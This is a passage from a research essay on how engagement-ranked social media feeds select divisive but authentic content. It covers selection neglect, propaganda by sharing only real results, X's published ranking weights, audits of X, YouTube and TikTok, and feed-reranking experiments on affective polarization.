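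Farina and colleagues also tested their model on people. Senders chose one or three pieces of evidence from pools of up to 50. As the pool grew, senders showed more favorable evidence and receivers became more skeptical, but not skeptical enough. Some senders withheld misleadingly good evidence when the truth was unfavorable, which a ranking formula would not do unless its designers built in that restraint.

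Investors make a related mistake when they learn from other people's results. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game. It was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, probably because people who choose their investments well leave a better-looking record. If so, selection neglect does more harm when the selector is more skilled, which matters for premise five, that more capable AI strengthens the effect.

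*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a theory paper, interprets experiments of this kind as evidence that people are skeptical, but not enough. None of these experiments used political footage. People watching a feed don't know how the items were selected and may want to believe what they see, which should make it harder to correct for the selection. But they know from experience that news is mostly about unusual events.

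### Two feeds of true clips

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 filmed encounters between police and protesters, the police commit misconduct in 100, protesters are violent in another 100, and nobody does anything wrong in the other 9,800. One feed shows 20 clips of police misconduct, and another shows 20 clips of protester violence. Every clip is authentic and, for simplicity, unambiguous.

A viewer who has no idea how often the police commit misconduct might consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If this viewer takes the clips as a random sample of encounters, Bayes' rule gives an estimated rate equal to the number of misconduct clips plus one, divided by the total number of clips plus two. The estimate is 21/22, or about 95%, after the first feed and 1/22, or about 5%, after the other, while the true rate is 1%.

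Now suppose the viewer knows that the first feed would show 20 misconduct clips whenever at least 20 existed. The clips then show only that at least 20 of the 10,000 encounters involved misconduct, so the viewer's estimate rises from 50% to 50.1%. The viewer learns almost nothing from the feed but isn't misled by it.

Few people are that open-minded about the police, so the table also includes a viewer who starts with an estimate of 1% and holds it about as firmly as if they had already watched 100 encounters.

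| Starting estimate | How the viewer treats the clips | After 20 misconduct clips | After 20 protester-violence clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (uniform prior) | As a random sample | 95% | 5% |
| No idea (uniform prior) | Knows the selection rule | About 50% | About 50% |
| About 1% | As a random sample | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| About 1% | Knows the selection rule | 1.2% | 1% |

Prior knowledge protects viewers a good deal, though the third viewer still overestimates misconduct by a factor of more than 17 after the first feed. It probably helps less with judging how often the police are at fault when an encounter goes wrong. Here they are at fault half the time, but few viewers would have any independent basis for a figure. Someone with a uniform prior who took the clips as typical would estimate 21/22 after one feed and 1/22 after the other, which are equally large errors in opposite directions.

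If people neglected selection about half as much as they could, as in Enke's experiments, their average answers would be around 73% and 27%. Those averages could hide a sharper split, with some viewers accepting the feed completely and others barely changing their answers.

Someone who followed both feeds would see 20 clips of each kind and would correctly divide the blame evenly. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* describes a similar result about courts, a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a jury wrongly treats the evidence as a random sample but still reaches the right decision when both sides produce evidence. But a person with both feeds and no prior idea of the rate would also conclude that the police commit misconduct in half of all encounters. Opposite selections can leave people with an accurate view of who is to blame while making conflict look far more common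 than it is.

### A propagandist who shares only real results

The tobacco industry used this kind of selection in the 1950s. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies. The committee also supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry valued his research because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking.

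Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, tell this history and build a computer model of the strategy. Scientists in the model compare two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. The scientists start with random opinions, and policymakers start out doubtful about B. Each round then has four steps:

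1. Every scientist who currently favors B tries it a fixed number of times. Those who favor A learn nothing new about B from their own work.
2. The scientists update their opinions by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. A propagandist looks through all the results and sends policymakers only those in which B worked less than half the time.
4. Each policymaker updates on the results of the scientists they follow and on what the propagandist sends.

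Nobody in the model invents or alters a result, yet under many settings the policymakers become nearly certain that A is better while the scientists correctly settle on B. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lag only slightly behind the scientists'.

One setting in the paper shows why this happens. There are 20 scientists, and each one testing treatment B runs ten trials. B works 55% of the time, but by chance about 26% of results show it working in fewer than half the trials. When all 20 scientists test B, the propagandist therefore has about five misleading results to share each round. An average result multiplies a policymaker's odds on B by about 1.2, but an average misleading one cuts them nearly in half. The scientists' influence balances the propagandist's when a policymaker follows about 16 of the 20 scientists, and policymakers who follow fewer tend to move toward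 the wrong answer.

That calculation counts a misleading result twice if it comes from both a scientist and the propagandist. A policymaker who ignores duplicates needs to follow only nine scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting, and the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead.

The strategy fails when misleading results are rare. If each of the 20 scientists ran 1,000 trials instead of ten, fewer than one result in 1,000 would fall below half. If the treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial results would fall below half. The propagandist also does worse when policymakers follow more scientists. Adding scientists doesn't reliably help if policymakers keep following the same number, because the extra research gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Something similar could happen as people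 film more protests but have no more time to watch the footage.

Weatherall and colleagues also model a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the favorable ones. Sharing other people's results often works better, particularly when the scientific community is large and the problem is hard, because the propagandist doesn't have to pay for the research. They argue that outright fraud is unnecessary, riskier and often less effective, but their simulations don't include fraud and so don't test this claim.

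In another version of the model, a well-meaning journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still move toward the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picks two results at random, and often much more slowly. Giving both sides equal space is misleading when the evidence mostly supports one side, so it does not always correct the problem.

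The paper describes its policymakers as updating rationally on the evidence available to them. They apply Bayes' rule to each result but never consider why it reached them, which is complete selection neglect. The paper acknowledges that policymakers might be able to adjust for filtered evidence. Since many people in Enke's experiments did correct for selection, the model probably overstates how easily real audiences would be misled. It also has a single propagandist pushing everyone in the same direction. Dividing the public would take two propagandists with separate audiences, as in the two-feeds example.

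### A larger pool or a better predictor

The propagandist in the model reads every result, but a ranking system has to use predictions to find its material. Its success depends on how many items are available and how accurate its predictions are. A simple calculation separates the effects of these two factors.

If divisiveness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and items are independent, the most divisive item in a pool of 10,000 will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. In a pool of a million, it will be about 4.9, so a pool a hundred times larger has a top item only about a quarter more extreme.

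A ranker that can't observe divisiveness directly has to choose the item with the highest predicted score. Let r be the correlation between that score and true divisiveness, where 0 means the predictor is useless and 1 means it is perfect. If the two are jointly normal, the chosen item's expected divisiveness, in standard deviations above the mean, is r times what it would be with a perfect predictor. An imperfect predictor does worse because part of a very high score is usually due to error. The table gives the expected divisiveness in the same units.

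| Pool | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 items | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 million items | 1.5 | 2.9 |

With the smaller pool and the weaker predictor, the chosen item would typically be more divisive than about 88% of the pool. Making the pool a hundred times larger raises that to about 93%, while keeping the smaller pool and doubling the predictor's r raises it to about 99%. Matching the doubled r by enlarging the pool alone would take tens of trillions of items.

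Feeds show many items, which makes pool size somewhat more important. With a perfect predictor, the top 20 items average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 10,000 and 4.3 in a pool of a million. Doubling r still has a larger effect. But the pool must also contain enough clips of the kind being selected. If misconduct occurs in one encounter in 100, filling a feed with 20 clips of it takes about 2,000 filmed encounters. An editor with only 200 would have about two such clips, however good their judgment.

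More capable AI would mainly raise r, while phones and cameras enlarge the pool of items to select from. Tests that give language models a fixed set of facts hold the pool constant, so they can help isolate the effect of better selection. Because r cannot exceed 1, a predictor at 0.8 can improve by at most a quarter, while one at 0.3 could double.

The comparison depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. If a few items are vastly more divisive than the rest, pool size matters much more. For some such distributions, a hundredfold larger pool makes the top item ten times as extreme, and the larger pool then beats the better predictor. But a predictor that is usually accurate and occasionally far off may fill the top of its ranking with mistakes, and a larger pool would then mostly add more mistakes.

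Real items aren't independent. A million posts may include thousands of copies of the same clip, so a system has fewer than a million distinct items to choose from. An item may also divide one audience and bore another, so systems that predict each user's reactions separately have an advantage.

The calculation also assumes that the ranker ranks items by how divisive they are. If it ranks by predicted engagement instead, better predictions would raise r only to the extent that divisive items attract more engagement.

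## What engagement-ranked feeds select

Outsiders know a good deal about how X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts, because it has published parts of its ranking code since 2023. Audits have found that its feed favored angry and hostile political posts, which supports much of the third premise, that engagement-based ranking favors divisive items. But the auditors rarely checked whether those posts were authentic or ambiguous, and audits of YouTube have had more mixed results.

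### How X scores a post

X's ranking software works in the usual way: it gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each one and sorts them by a single score, with some adjustments and filters at the end. It calculates the score by multiplying the predicted chance of each action, such as a like or a reply, by that action's fixed weight and adding up the results.

In symbols, a post's score is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted chance of one action and each w is the weight X gives that action. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* list the weights that Twitter published in 2023. They include these:

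| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |

CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early account from a research center at New York University, describes a reply as worth 27 reposts, but by the weights in the table it is worth 27 likes.

In the earlier example, 4% of viewers liked a festival clip and 0.1% replied to it, while 2% liked the scuffle clip and 3% replied. If the model predicts those same percentages, the 2023 weights give these scores:

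- Festival: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.034
- Scuffle: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.415

The scuffle clip scores about 12 times as high, with half as many likes. If the model also predicted that the poster would respond to half of the replies, that would add 75 × 0.015, or about 1.1. Arguing back could therefore add more to the score than all the likes and replies together.

The weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted, so one reply doesn't cancel out 27 likes. Rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's newer code. Under the 2023 weights, likes and replies contribute equally when a viewer is 27 times as likely to like a post as to reply to it. Replies dominate the scuffle clip's score because viewers are more likely to reply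 to it than to like it.

### What X has changed

In January 2026 X published the code for a new system, whose predictions come from a model based on the Grok language model (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). On 13 August it added the weights it was actually using, according to a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026).

The new model predicts about 60 actions. In the August code, a like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen to 5, or 20 if the viewer and the poster followed each other. Posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow lost a quarter of their score. The table applies these rules to the two clips, counting only likes and replies.

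| Weights | Festival | Scuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.034 | 0.415 |
| August 2026, viewer follows both posters but neither follows back | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| August 2026, festival from a mutual follow and scuffle from a stranger | 0.040 | 0.120 |

In the table's last row, the scuffle clip's lead shrinks from a factor of 12 to a factor of three. The formula also subtracts points for unwelcome posts. In August, a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a summary of X's releases by the commentator Mick. In the second row, the scuffle would lose its lead if viewers were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on it than on the festival. So a clip that provokes replies does well only if it doesn't put many people off.

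Mick reports that by early December the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, while the weight for a like was 0.708. X had also begun checking whether posts were labeled as pushing people to reply. According to its documentation, these posts lose their points for predicted replies, but one of the necessary settings isn't public, so Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was active. An ambiguous clip might not get this label anyway, because people will argue about it without being pushed to reply.

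Weights alone don't show what a feed selects, because the predictions depend on how users behave. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that the 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them. Researchers therefore have to study the feeds directly, and the main audits of X all measured versions older than the 2026 system.

### Angrier tweets than a chronological feed

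For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets from the timelines of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that the ranking software would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about these tweets in random order.

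Of the political tweets in the ranked timeline, 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological timeline. Users reported feeling worse about the other side after reading ranked tweets than after reading chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.17 moves the average answer to about the 57th percentile of answers about the chronological tweets. These are immediate reactions to single tweets, so they don't show a lasting change in anyone's feelings.

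Users saw more tweets from the other side in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. The other side's share of political tweets was 16%, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline, while the share from users' own side was 50%, compared with 48%. This fits Alexander's account, in which each side's posts give the other something to answer, better than it fits the idea that the feed hides opposing views.

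The researchers also asked whether the ranking gives people what they want. Compared with the chronological timeline, users were slightly more interested in seeing tweets like those in the ranked timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but less interested in its political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and hostile than the engagement-ranked timeline. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new selection also did not significantly change how users felt about the two sides. People seem to object to hostility mainly when they are its target, so ranking tweets by what users say they want would not necessarily make a feed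 less divisive.

The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels gave similar results for anger, partisanship and hostility. That makes it less likely that the differences come only from how partisans interpret each other's posts.

### Posts that clash with users' values

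For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked each user how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model labeled the values expressed in each post. Using all the posts from the accounts a person followed as a baseline, the researchers measured which ones X was more likely to put in that person's "For You" feed.

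The researchers then compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and the other by how much the ranking favored posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the orderings matched, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the ranking's preferences conflicted weakly with those values, at −0.15. Most of the conflict came from Democrats, at −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence of a conflict is firm only for Democrats.

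Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Both parties tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that did not match theirs (a correlation of −0.07, compared with 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. On this account, Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranking software learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again.

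The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The 27-to-1 ratio comes from the 2023 code, which X may have changed by the time of the study. Another explanation is that the ranking simply favored conservative posts. It raised posts about tradition, security and following rules, and lowered posts about caring and nature. This pattern could produce the same difference between the parties even if no Democrat had replied in anger. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

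Users in the study were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with, but Stanford University's news article about the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

X did not respond to a request for comment from the technology news site 404 Media, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favored replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier confirmed that predicted replies had been the main reason people saw "ragebait", because angry replies brought them more of it. Bier said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the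 weight four times as large, not 15. Bier gave no data for the reduction, but the admission about angry replies supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues propose.

A post can clash with a reader's values without being hostile, as a calm post in favor of church weddings might. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feeds should favor, and the order of posts in the resulting feeds was unrelated to their order on X. This is closer to what would happen if X's ranking ignored people's values than if it worked against them.

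### More activists and entertainers, less news

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 on how X's feed affects political attitudes. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both their ranked and their chronological feeds, about 268,000 posts from each type of feed. The table shows the share of posts in each category.

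| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

News outlets lost more than half of their share. Part of this loss may come from using a chronological feed as the baseline, since it gives the most space to accounts that post most often, and many news outlets post all day. A ranking that ignored how often accounts post would cut their share even if it did not penalize news.

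The ranking promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, among both Democrats and other users. This resembles the two hypothetical feeds of protest clips, in which each audience sees clips that suit one side. An activist account may share only real clips but choose them to support its cause, whereas a news outlet has at least some professional reason to report what doesn't fit a one-sided account. But Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by type and posts by political leaning, and did not check whether the activists' posts were true or one-sided.

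Other results fit the premise less well. Entertainment gained the most, and the share of political posts rose by only about four percentage points. The averages also show little sign that the ranking favored arguments. Posts averaged 722 comments and 13,212 likes in the ranked feed, against 145 comments and 2,781 likes in the chronological feed, or a little over five comments per 100 likes in both. If the ranking had strongly favored quarrels over merely popular posts, that ratio should have been higher in the ranked feed. This test is crude, because a few enormous posts dominate the averages and the ranking predicts each viewer's own reaction.

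### YouTube and TikTok

Audits of YouTube often use automated accounts in place of people. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 such accounts viewing histories with different political leanings, then followed the site's recommendations. Partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their leanings. As the accounts followed more recommendations, they were shown more videos from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially the accounts furthest to the right. Such videos never exceeded about 2.5% of recommendations, although more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

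*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared YouTube's recommendations with what people chose for themselves. Automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some then kept copying those users, while others watched only what YouTube recommended. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than those that kept copying users, and the difference was largest for accounts that had copied the most partisan users. When accounts with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

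The two results are compatible because YouTube's recommendations can lean toward a viewer's side, but less than the viewer's own choices do. Milli and colleagues also note that many viewers of extreme channels arrive through subscriptions or links from other sites. These findings weaken the premise for YouTube, at least if "divisive" means partisan or extreme.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments on TikTok with automated accounts over 27 weeks of the 2024 American presidential race. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, they report that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more material from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most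 of the imbalance, and differences in likes, views and comments did not explain it. This result is closer to the pattern on X, but automated accounts can't get angry or reply, so the study could not detect a loop like the one Epstein and colleagues propose.

### Hostility is easier to measure than ambiguity

The audits measured anger, hostility, values, political leaning and type of account. None of these measures would distinguish the scuffle clip from a post calling all protesters thugs, or from a generated video of a scuffle that never happened. The audits support the premise as worded, since hostile posts are divisive, but they don't show whether rankers favor real, ambiguous items.

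In an audit, researchers could measure ambiguity by asking people on both sides to describe what the same posts show. Posts that the two sides describe differently would count as ambiguous. The researchers could then compare these with equally angry posts that both sides describe in the same way, and see which the ranking favors. They would also need to check where the posts came from. The data from Milli and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because each participant rated only tweets from their own timeline.

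Zoey Chen and Jonah Berger (2013) found in *When, Why, and How Controversy Causes Conversation* that moderately controversial news articles drew more comments than either uncontroversial or highly controversial ones. They argue that controversy makes a topic more interesting but less comfortable to discuss. If the same is true of ambiguous clips, a ranking that rewards replies would favor some of them, but not the most controversial. However, Chen and Berger rated how controversial the topics were, and footage of a controversial topic can be unambiguous.

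There is more evidence on hostility, and it conflicts. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed about 2.7 million posts from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing side was associated with about 67% higher odds that people would share the post. Studies of this kind can't separate the effect of the words from the tastes of the people who follow those accounts.

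An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, however, suggests that hostility may earn a platform less than critics suppose. Milli and colleagues report that when the experimenters moved hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds, users liked and shared posts as much as before. If hostile posts drew much more engagement than the posts that took their place, likes and shares should have fallen. But likes and shares don't include replies, and Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply far more weight than either. A ranking could promote hostile posts because they are predicted to draw replies, even if they bring the company no more likes or shares.

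### How readers and creators respond

An audit captures a feed at one moment, but users' clicks change what the ranking shows later. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modeled this feedback loop and tested the model with human participants. Participants saw a list of ten news reports, ranging from strongly left to strongly right, chose one to read, and said whether they would like or share it.

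In a first experiment, 432 participants saw the reports in random order. Moving a report up one place made people about 1.09 times as likely to click it, so the top report was a little more than twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth, all else being equal. People tended to choose reports from their own side. About 50% of participants on the far left and 47% on the far right liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

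A second experiment, with 1,534 participants, compared two rankings that changed as people used them. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list and each click earned a report one point. In the other, people on the left, right and center each had a separate list based only on their own group's choices, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points. Under that rule, a click is worth an average of 51 points from a group that likes or shares half of what it reads and 36 from a group that likes or shares 35%. People with strong views therefore had about 1.4 times as much influence per click.

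Reports from the center were the most popular in the neutral version. In the other version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on strongly partisan reports from their own side, and 15–20% less often on reports from the center. The loop had moved material favored by the most partisan readers up the list, where less partisan readers on the same side were more likely to choose it.

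All ten reports in a list covered the same event and came from real news outlets, so the ranking changed what people read without adding any fabricated items. This makes the experiment more relevant to the claim than most audits. But each report had a label showing its political leaning, so participants chose between known sides rather than interpreting something ambiguous. The reward for likes and shares was also extreme, and the researchers ran only three independent lists for each topic and version. They changed the reward and the separation of the groups together, and their simulations suggest that the separation affected polarization more. They defined polarization as the distance between what the two sides clicked on and did not measure dislike.

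The same kind of loop can also promote falsehoods. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a related model in which giving more weight to likes and shares amplifies misinformation. The mechanism doesn't favor authentic content over fabricated content if both draw the same reactions.

Ranking can also change what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes a stronger claim, that feedback from audiences to creators is by far the largest effect of social media. Both are arguments rather than measurements, but there is some evidence that people learn from feedback what to post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression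 in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later.

If creators learn in this way, ranking also affects what real material gets made. Someone who knows that confrontations do well can go to a protest, provoke a steward and film the reaction. The clip would be authentic because the steward's reaction was real, but the confrontation would not have happened without the reward for posting it. A creator could also learn to stage the whole scene with actors, but that clip would be fabricated.

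This kind of learning would also make audits harder to interpret. People who adapt to the ranking appear in chronological feeds too, and the ranking may have led users to some of the accounts they follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one may therefore understate the ranking's long-term effect on what people see.

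## Whether changing a feed changes polarization

An audit can show what a ranking puts in front of people, but not how it changes them. Several teams have tested the fourth premise, that such selection raises polarization, by experimenting with real users' feeds. Moving hostile posts up or down a feed changed people's warmth toward the other party by about two degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, or the reverse, had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

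### Moving hostile posts up or down

The closest test of the claim is an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, because it changed only where existing posts appeared. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feed before they saw it.

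A language model picked out the political posts and then checked each one for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased judgments about politicized facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the experiment began, about 11% of the posts in participants' feeds were hostile, or roughly 17 of the 158 posts they viewed on an average day.

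For three days, the extension left everyone's feed unaltered. Two experiments then ran side by side for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half, who saw 91% fewer of them than the other half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of a random half, who saw 23% more of them than the other half. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's own attitudes.

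The table shows how each group differed from its control group, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The brackets give 95% intervals, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the study | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
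| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Both intervals in the top row come close to zero, so either result alone could be a fluke, but it is less likely that both are. If adding and removing hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, the two experiments together give an effect of about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no change to X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey, and nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

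One group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other about four more, yet their feelings shifted by similar amounts. The confidence intervals are wide, so the similarity may be due to chance. The added posts may also have had a stronger effect than the usual ones, since they matched the reader's politics and came from outside the reader's own feed.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in replies or time spent on X either, and hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. This weighs somewhat against the idea that hostile posts rise in feeds because people reply to them, although a study of this size could have missed modest differences.

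The experiment leaves much of the claim untested. The researchers selected posts for hostility, and a post that endorses violence against the other party isn't ambiguous. The model rated only a post's text, so it would not have moved the scuffle clip with a neutral caption. The posts already existed, but some of those moved up or down were presumably false, and the researchers did not sort them by truth.

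In an exploratory analysis, people whose feeds had a larger share of posts with biased judgments about politicized facts felt colder toward the other party by the end. So did people whose feeds had a larger share of posts expressing partisan dislike or opposing cooperation. Every hostile post expressed at least four attitudes at once, so it is hard to tell which of them accounted for the colder feelings.

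### Five rankings meant to reduce division

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ways of ranking feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The project began as a competition for researchers to design better feeds. Three of the rankings tested were winning entries, and the team designed the other two. The sample was 9,386 American adults who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings, and each of the others received one of the five new ones.

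The main outcome was an index combining the thermometer gap with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The table shows changes in this index, measured in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
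| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties would probably value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
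| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political leanings | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

Diverse Approval is the only one of the five that ranks by approval from opposing sides, which is the usual meaning of bridging-based ranking. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier finds the posts in a user's feed that concern political or social issues.
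2. A language model scores posts from a separate stock, from 1 to 5, for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find them, and does the same for an average Republican.
3. The lower of the two scores becomes the post's bridging score. A post needs at least a 3 to qualify.
4. The system replaces the posts from the first step with qualifying posts, favoring those with higher scores.

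Unlike ranking by popularity, this method uses the lower of the two parties' scores. Suppose a post calling the steward in the scuffle a thug gets a 5 from one party and a 1 from the other, while a post about how the protesters and the council later agreed on a route gets a 3 from both. Both posts average 3, but the first has a bridging score of 1 and the second a score of 3, so only the second qualifies. The experiment used a language model's guesses of each party's approval instead of actual ratings, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses.

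The two rankings with "bridging" in their names are based on tone instead. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" starts with a post's score for constructive qualities, then subtracts half its toxicity score and half its score for rhetoric such as moral outrage. A post that scores 0.8 for constructive qualities and 0.6 for toxicity ends up with 0.5, so it ranks below a milder post that scores 0.6 for constructive qualities and 0 for toxicity.

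Taken together, the five rankings reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5, but the interval for that change includes zero (−3.0 to 0.1). Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, while the index's is about 0.02. However, the estimates for all five rankings point the same way, and four of the rankings were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers did not choose this outcome because it happened to change.

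The 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray and colleagues treat them as similar. The earlier study asked only about feelings toward the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between feelings toward the two parties, which also shrinks when people cool toward their own. In the newer study, warming toward the other party and cooling toward one's own seem to have contributed about equally, although neither change was statistically significant alone. The figure comparable to the 2.1 would then be under one degree.

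Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect of the five rankings. It also reduced time on X by about half a minute a day, whereas the other four increased it. The intervals overlap far too much to order the five by effect with any confidence, but the experiment gives no particular support to the idea that promoting what both sides like is enough to reduce polarization. The two rankings that clearly reduced it did so by demoting hostile material and by adding news.

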